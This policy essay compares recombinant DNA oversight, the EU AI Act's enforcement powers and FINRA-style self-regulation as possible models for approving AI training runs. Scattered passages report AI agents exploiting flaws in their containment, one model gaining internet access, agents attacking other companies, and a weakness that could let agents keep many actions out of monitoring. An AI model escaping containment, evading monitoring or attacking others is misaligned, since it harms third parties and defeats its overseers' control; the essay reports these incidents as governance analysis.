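In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an expert committee and write guidelines. The pause had no legal force, but scientists seem to have kept to it.

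About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Some thought the dangers were imaginary. Near the end, lawyers warned that laboratories could face lawsuits after an accident, which made an agreement more attractive. The participants concluded that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few were too dangerous to try yet. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda.

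NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended. Its members were also nearly all scientists at first. They spent more than a year on the guidelines, which the NIH director issued in June 1976.

### How the guidelines sorted experiments

The guidelines rated containment on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with open benches, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, measured how unlikely the host bacterium was to survive outside the laboratory. In an EK2 strain, at most one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA without special laboratory conditions.

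A researcher could partly make up for a lower level of containment on one scale with a higher level on the other. DNA from monkeys, apes or humans might carry viruses that infect people, so most work with it needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. For other mammals, P3 and EK2 were enough. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing engineered organisms outdoors.

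Nobody had measured the risks of recombinant DNA experiments. The committee ranked experiments mostly by how closely related the DNA's source organism was to humans and whether that organism caused disease. It set no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

Each institution also needed its own biosafety committee to check the laboratory and the training of its staff. From 1978 at least a fifth of this committee's members, and never fewer than two, had to come from outside the institution. NIH gradually handed these local committees most of the approvals. By the mid-1980s the work was divided roughly like this:

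| Kind of experiment | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Cloning genes for very potent toxins, spreading resistance to useful drugs, or releasing engineered organisms outdoors | NIH, after advice from the RAC, and the local committee |
| Most work with disease-causing organisms or whole animals, or with more than 10 litres of culture | The local committee, before the work began |
| Other work at the lowest level of containment | The researcher, who notified the local committee on starting |
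| Most work with K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* | The researcher, because the guidelines exempted it |

Some towns wanted a say too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings about a P3 laboratory that Harvard planned to build, and asked for a halt to the riskier work while a board of residents studied the question. After months of hearing evidence from both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research proceed with some extra safeguards, and the city then made the NIH guidelines part of its law. The board's laypeople reached a sensible judgment on a technical subject, although they had months to do it and a fairly narrow question to answer.

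### Relaxing the rules

Evidence soon suggested that the guidelines were stricter than necessary. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12 was so poorly adapted to the human gut that added genes were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists tested one of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory. They put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Biologists had also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, so an unaltered animal gene would rarely work in a bacterium.

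NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, 1980, and 1982. Two members of the RAC proposed making them entirely voluntary, but the committee chose to keep them as a condition of funding.

Congress could hardly have changed a statute so fast. NIH had to publish its proposals and hear comments, but it did not need a vote, and the people reading the new evidence were also drafting the revision. They wanted to do the experiments themselves, and critics said at the time that biologists were judging their own case. The makeup of the early committee supports that criticism. The scientists were probably right about K-12 anyway. Researchers have since done an enormous number of these experiments without a known outbreak. That record can't show how much the early precautions helped, because the original danger may have been very small.

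The committee did worse when a question fell outside its members' field. In 1983 NIH approved the outdoor release of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, though the committee, which was strong in molecular biology, had little expertise in ecology. Opponents sued, and federal courts blocked the trial because NIH had not properly considered the environmental effects. The first releases took place in 1987, after a review by the Environmental Protection Agency.

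### Why companies could ignore the committee

NIH funds research but has no general power to regulate it. An institution that took its money for recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all such work, including privately funded projects, or risk losing its grants. In 1980, Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Italy and Israel without his university's permission. NIH withdrew some of his funding, a serious penalty for an academic, but only after he had treated the patients.

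A company that took no federal money faced no such penalty. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills, some of which would have bound private laboratories, but none passed. Many scientists lobbied against them, partly because they feared a law would be harder to relax than guidelines. From 1980 companies could register their work with NIH voluntarily and keep their trade secrets confidential. Many followed the guidelines because they worried about lawsuits and local ordinances and would later need approval for their products. But NIH could not inspect a company that chose not to participate.

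### Gene therapy and two sets of reviewers

In the 1980s the RAC also took on gene therapy, which puts genes into patients to treat disease. A trial at an institution with NIH funding needed approval from NIH, which acted on the committee's advice. It also needed permission from the FDA, which has legal authority over trials of new drugs whoever pays for them. The FDA reviewed applications confidentially, while the RAC met in public and discussed ethics as well as safety. The first patient in an approved trial, a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder, received treatment in September 1990.

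Having both reviews made more sense when every trial was new. By the mid-1990s, many applications resembled earlier ones, and researchers were answering similar questions twice. In 1996, NIH director Harold Varmus proposed abolishing the RAC. He kept it after objections, but in 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve trials, leaving that decision to the FDA. The committee could still discuss unusual trials in public, and researchers still had to report serious side effects to both agencies.

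Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a large dose of a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later after a massive immune reaction.

The FDA found that his blood ammonia level had been too high for him to take part under the trial's rules. The researchers had not promptly reported liver reactions in earlier participants that should have stopped the trial, and the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment. The head of the university's gene therapy institute owned part of a company with an interest in the research.

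The two agencies did not share what they knew. The RAC had reviewed the trial in 1995. According to later accounts, the researchers had agreed to inject the virus into an ordinary vein, but during talks with the FDA they switched back to the artery that feeds the liver and did not tell the committee.

After the death, NIH asked other researchers using the same type of virus for their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events. The guidelines required them to report such events to NIH, but they had reported only 39. Most of the patients were already very ill, so many of these events probably had other causes. The FDA knew about many of the events but treated the reports as confidential. The public committee therefore lacked data that the FDA had but could not discuss openly.

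NIH then barred researchers from enrolling patients until the RAC had finished its review, and it built a shared database of side effects with the FDA. This dealt with the reporting problem but kept both reviews. In December 2013 an Institute of Medicine study requested by NIH recommended limiting the committee's public review to trials that other reviewers could not assess adequately and that also involved something new, such as an untried way of delivering genes. NIH accepted this in 2014. In 2019 it renamed the committee, ended its review of individual trials, and gave it a broader advisory role on emerging technologies. Local biosafety committees kept their role in reviewing trials.

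The review was removed more than two decades after its value came into doubt in 1996. The FDA could have handled routine trials alone much earlier, as long as someone still discussed novel trials in public and received reports of harm.

### Who would approve a training run

Proposals to license the training of AI models go back at least to 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered two ways to enforce safety standards. A supervisory authority could identify and punish breaches, or the government could license the release of frontier models "and potentially the development". The paper also raised the possibility of assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all contributors endorsed every claim.

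A US administration could do only part of this without Congress. The Institute for Law and AI thought the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, was among the most promising existing sources of authority for a licence to create a model. In theory, the government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its requirements, or order the other companies to put different work first. The institute thought this unlikely because no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. The act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects those companies from antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to set how fast their training runs should grow, which would be close to what Berg and his colleagues asked for in 1974.

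The institute also lists conditions on federal funding among the promising tools. NIH's authority came from such conditions, but they would have much less effect on companies that train models with private investment.

Belfield would instead use access to chips to enforce staged rules that could eventually require a regulator to approve training runs. In its risk assessment, a developer would make a structured case that the planned run was acceptably safe, setting out the abilities it expected the model to have, its security measures and its testing plans. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. To find secret runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for one. An international agency would monitor the national regulators, and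 countries without a certified system could not import the chips. Unlike NIH's rules, this scheme would cover privately funded work, but the governments that control chip exports would have to agree to it.

OpenAI's position in September 2026 left approval with the developer. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines refer to safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level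 of capability brings new complexity.

By November, a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to staff use and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This arrangement is something like a local biosafety committee with no equivalent of the NIH overseeing it.

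OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. The company used teams of AI agents to attack its own containment, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

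In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards but specified that they were not meant as a system for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Two months later, its leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce this or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

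Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give the government more power. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Regulators could block training above certain capability thresholds if safeguards had not kept up, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

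Others would not permit the most powerful systems at all. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Someone would still have to decide which planned training runs could produce such a system.

### Why a training run is harder to classify

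A biosafety committee in 1976 knew where the DNA came from and which bacterium would receive it before anyone started work, so it could use these facts to estimate the danger, though its estimate could be wrong. An AI developer knows how much computing power and what data it will use, but can't tell from these which dangerous abilities the model will acquire. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to assume that any model more advanced than the existing ones could be dangerous, and suggested a compute threshold as a first way to identify candidates. Such a threshold measures the size of the project, so it resembles the NIH rule about 10 litres of culture more than the NIH list of dangerous organisms.

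OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because those come from its internal code. A general measure like this would also be of little use in judging a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon.

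The evidence on E. coli K-12 was useful for years because laboratories everywhere kept using the same strain. Each frontier model is different, so a reassuring result from one may not apply to its successor, which may also be better at escaping containment. Unlike the bacteria, AI agents can search for flaws in their containment, and OpenAI's agents have found and used such flaws during training and testing. A sandbox that is adequate at the start of a run may therefore be inadequate by the end.

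A regulator could still sort training runs by the containment they need and adjust the requirements as the model develops. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it required its strictest security for all work on its Astra models because they might have a critical level of cyber capability. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems. A regulator might let a run begin under stated security conditions and require tests at set points. If a result exceeded an agreed limit, the developer would need new permission to continue.

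Such decisions might come up within days, while the RAC usually met only a few times a year. An expert committee could set the tests and limits and revise them often, as the RAC did. Officials or independent evaluators inside the company would have to apply them during the run and have the authority to stop it.

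## The EU AI Act: one Commission office for models, national authorities for most other systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, separates authority over AI models from authority over the products that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. A product that uses one, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, is an AI system. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to its AI Office. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems.

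### Who holds which power

| Body | Role | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems | 75, 88–94 |
| National market surveillance authorities | Supervise most AI systems and can take them off the market | 70, 74, 79 |
| Notifying authorities, also national | Designate and monitor notified bodies | 28 |
| Notified bodies | Assess high-risk systems before sale where the Act requires an outside check | 31, 43 |
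| AI Board, with a representative from each member state | Coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission | 65, 66 |
| Scientific panel of independent experts | Advises the AI Office and can formally warn the Commission about a model | 68, 90 |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Write harmonised standards | 40 |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Supervises AI systems that EU institutions use | 74 |

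The split is awkward when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It gives the AI Office exclusive authority over a system's maker if that company, or another in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The Office also has exclusive authority over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some systems built by model developers, including those for medical devices, critical infrastructure and courts.

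For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The Act's articles on models contain no equivalent right of entry, so the AI Office depends on documents and on testing the model.

### From training run to fine

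The Act sets a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale. Under Article 52, a developer that plans to sell access to a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument.

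A smaller model can also come under the stricter rules. The scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is as capable as those above the threshold. The Commission then decides whether to act.

The developer can train the model and release it to customers without a licence or approval from any authority, and notification does not start an approval process.

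The developer has continuing duties. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models of any size to provide technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks found, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

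If the AI Office doubts that the developer has complied, it can request documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act sets no deadline for moving through these steps.

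Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice.

These powers are weakest before release, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model that is not yet on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI test behind the attack used Sol, the company's flagship, as well as the unreleased model. The Commission could argue that the duties for a model already on sale also cover its use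 in the company's own tests. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was pre-release testing.

### A hiring tool built on the same model

Suppose a German software company uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a retailer buys it. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software company will have to manage the tool's risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

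The company can then declare its own compliance. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require a notified body, so a hiring tool gets less outside checking before sale than a breast implant does.

Germany has made the Bundesnetzagentur, its federal network regulator, the central authority for the EU AI Act, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

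| Fault | Who can act |
|---|---|
| The model's developer gave the software company inadequate documentation | The AI Office, to which the software company can complain |
| The software company did not check its data, and the tool ranks women too low | The Bundesnetzagentur |
| The retailer ignores the instructions and lets the tool reject people without human oversight | The Bundesnetzagentur |
| The retailer mishandles applicants' personal data | A data protection authority, under a separate law |
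| The model's developer sells its own hiring tool, which is faulty | The AI Office |
| The retailer misuses the developer's tool | The Bundesnetzagentur |

A bank that used the same model for credit decisions would probably answer to another office, because Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, supervises AI in regulated financial services.

It may be hard to tell which company caused a fault. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that a language model's biases recur in the products built on it. If the tool ranks women too low, the software company may have used poor data, or the model may have favoured men from the start. The Bundesnetzagentur could make the software company correct the tool or stop selling it, but could not order the developer to change the model. It could only ask the Commission to use its powers.

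When the AI Office supervises the tool itself, a national authority that suspects a breach can also ask the office to look into it. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, and the developer may have updated the model several times by then.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The high-risk rules use general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn the planned rules into technical standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by the end of April 2025.

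The standards bodies missed that date. The Omnibus cited this delay and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons to postpone the high-risk rules. In November 2026, The Legal 500 still described the extra time as a chance to finalise the standards.

Without a listed standard, the maker of a hiring tool lacks the presumption of conformity that such a standard provides. It must decide for itself how to show that its data are good enough, and an authority may later disagree.

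The Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission first proposed a timetable that depended partly on whether the standards were ready. The final law has fixed dates, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

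If the start date had been tied to the standards, a slow committee that included regulated companies could have delayed the law. But a fixed date may pass before the standards are ready, as happened with medical devices.

Some hiring tools may remain exempt for longer. A tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if its maker significantly changes its design after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change, though it could alter a hiring tool's results more than anything else the maker does.

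The EU also tried to avoid another shortage of certifiers. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices and certain other products can temporarily assess the AI in them if they have shown the necessary competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the company applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a notified body. The Commission can withdraw it immediately if the notified body does it badly. The company still pays the fee but, unlike a device manufacturer, does not choose its certifier. At present this procedure affects few systems, mainly biometric ones.

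### A code for models in the meantime

The delayed standards concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a voluntary code of practice until harmonised standards exist.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code. They started in September 2024, took comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, and published the final text in July 2025. They finished about two months after the Act's deadline, but the work took less than ten months. By comparison, the high-risk standards were unfinished more than three years after the Commission requested them.

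One reason for the difference is that the experts could settle the wording themselves after hearing objections, whereas CEN and CENELEC seek consensus and put drafts to a vote of their national members. The experts also avoided some of the hardest decisions by letting each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

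A developer that signs the Code can use it to show how it meets its duties under the Act, because the Commission has judged the Code adequate for that purpose. Signing does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A developer that has not signed has the same duties and must show another way of meeting them. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through an implementing act, which could have made the code generally valid across the EU.

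### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model developers on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission privately about their agents' attacks on other companies before making the attacks public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

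The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, in two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

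Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August and reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. Under the Omnibus, a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. For models, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply with an Article 91 request, so ignoring these requests would have been risky whatever their title.

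On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The companies answered the August requests, and on 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission did so because it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,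 it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A developer with a duty to report incidents can't report those it hasn't noticed, so the AI Office also needs to know how well each developer monitors its agents.

Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies. But in November Virkkunen described the requests for information as a first step and an investigation as a possible later one. As of late November, the Commission had made public no steps against model developers other than such requests.

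It is too early to call this weak enforcement, because the Commission needs evidence to defend a fine or a recall in court. But developers can keep releasing models while they answer its questions. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The Commission also faces pressure against strict enforcement. President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law.

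Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channels that the AI Office has also opened for reporting problems. Employees and contractors of model developers can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This addresses a weakness seen in Boeing's certification unit, whose delegates were supposed to raise problems inside the company first. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, but ordinary users have no dedicated channel for complaints about developers' duties for their models, because the general complaints tool does not accept them.

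### Whether the bodies can do the work

The unit that enforces the rules on models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan, fewer than the FAA office that supervised Boeing's certification unit. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommends at least 160 people for model supervision by 2030, Lawfare reports.

The Commission has drawn on outside expertise to make up some of the difference. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. Outside advisers can help design an evaluation or interpret its results, but they are a poor substitute for permanent staff who follow a developer closely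 enough to notice what it left out of a report.

Virkkunen also says developers use outside experts to test their most capable models, and describes this as an obligation under the Act. The Act itself requires evaluation, but the detailed commitment to use independent evaluators comes from the Code, which allows exceptions. In an open letter described by Uuk, three policy groups object that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Gujarat trial suggests that a manageable first step would be for the AI Office to repeat a random sample of each developer's tests.

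Another objection concerns industry's influence over standards. Large companies can pay employees to attend committee meetings for years, which few charities or universities can afford. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that the international standards bodies had strong reputations and robust procedures but struggled with participation, the speed of the technology and questions of values. They also found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, which makes industry's influence hard to measure.

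Defenders of the system reply that the Act calls for balanced representation, that companies may ignore a standard and prove compliance in another way, and that the Commission reviews each standard before listing it. In that review, the Commission should notice if a standard leaves out a legal requirement. It is less likely to notice a limit that is slightly too generous, such as a limit on how much worse a hiring tool may perform for one group than for another. Technical experts can measure that difference, but how much of it to accept is a political choice. Roberts and Ziosi would leave the newest technical questions to faster-moving institutions.

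National capacity is uneven too. Germany has a law that names its authorities, but according to the Omnibus, delays in setting up authorities elsewhere helped make the original timetable unworkable. The postponement gives national authorities more time, and they can call on the scientific panel's experts for a fee. An authority in one country can act against a tool on its own market if the authority where the maker is based does nothing.

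The EU's other remedy has been to give the AI Office in Brussels sole responsibility for supervising the makers of many more products, including any hiring tool that a frontier developer sells under its own name. This spares smaller countries from supervising the largest AI companies, but it adds work for an office that already has too few people to check the models.

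## Brokers: an industry body under a government agency, and its proposed copy for AI

A brokerage that sells shares to the American public has to obey a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), as well as the government. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them and can expel them from the business. The SEC, which also supervises the PCAOB, oversees FINRA. FINRA is the best-known self-regulatory organisation in the United States, and in 2026 several AI developers and some officials in the Trump administration wanted to copy it for frontier AI.

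### How FINRA regulates brokers

Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA. Members' fees cover its costs, so it does not depend on Congress for money. Thomas, who wrote one of the AI proposals, says FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, and the board fills the public seats itself.

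FINRA's staff draft a rule, and if the board agrees, FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC invites public comment and then approves or rejects the rule, which can take up to 240 days if the rule is contested. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Some rules are exact, such as deadlines for reporting trades, but one requires "just and equitable principles of trade". FINRA's hearing panels decide what that phrase covers, so a private body partly defines acceptable conduct.

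FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years and riskier firms more often. Most firms accused of a breach settle. If a firm does not, a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to a FINRA council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

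### Brokers who offend again

The best-known evidence on misconduct comes from FINRA's public records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. Its measure of misconduct included events such as customer complaints that ended in a payment, regulatory penalties, and dismissals after an allegation. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 per cent. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

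About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to employ more offenders already than other firms did. FINRA could have barred more of these people. The study doesn't compare FINRA with a government agency doing the same work, so it can't show that self-regulation was to blame. But it weakens the argument that an industry will drive out offenders to protect its reputation, because some firms evidently found it worthwhile to hire them.

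FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them occasionally than pay for compliance.

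### Electricity rules that became binding after a blackout

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in 1968 as a voluntary council of power companies. It wrote rules for keeping the grid stable but could not punish anyone for ignoring them. In August 2003 an alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the utility's operators did not notice that power lines were touching overgrown trees. The outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found several breaches of NERC's voluntary rules, and their first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory.

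Congress did so in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC as the official reliability body, and NERC's first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Industry experts draft the standards and the industry votes on them, but NERC's trustees are independent of the companies. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself.

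FERC's power to order a standard has proved useful. Gunmen damaged a California substation in April 2013, and the following March FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline. Without such an order, NERC could be very slow. Cold weather disabled power stations in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance on protecting them. FERC approved the first binding cold-weather standards only in August 2021, six months after another freeze in Texas killed more than 200 people.

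### Why US law requires the government's approval

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give a private group the power to make law for everyone else. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. The justices objected that some companies would be regulating their own competitors. Four years later the court upheld a new coal law that let producers' boards propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change.

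The government must therefore have the last word, but courts disagree about how much control that requires. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private regulator for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than check that the regulator's rules fitted the statute. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted that change but objected to the regulator's enforcement powers. Other appeals courts disagreed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the first court to reconsider.

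FINRA's enforcement powers have faced a similar challenge. In 2022, a FINRA panel ordered that the brokerage Alpine Securities be expelled, partly over a $5,000 monthly fee on customers' accounts. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and opened a faster case that could have led to its immediate expulsion. Alpine sued, arguing that a private body could not hold such power.

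In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine in the faster case until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. Otherwise a private body could have closed the firm before any government official looked at the case. The preliminary ruling let FINRA continue its hearing and left open whether FINRA's hearing officers should be government appointees. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

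### The AI proposal in 2026

Thomas first proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Google's framework adopted FINRA's structure for a new body called a "FARO".

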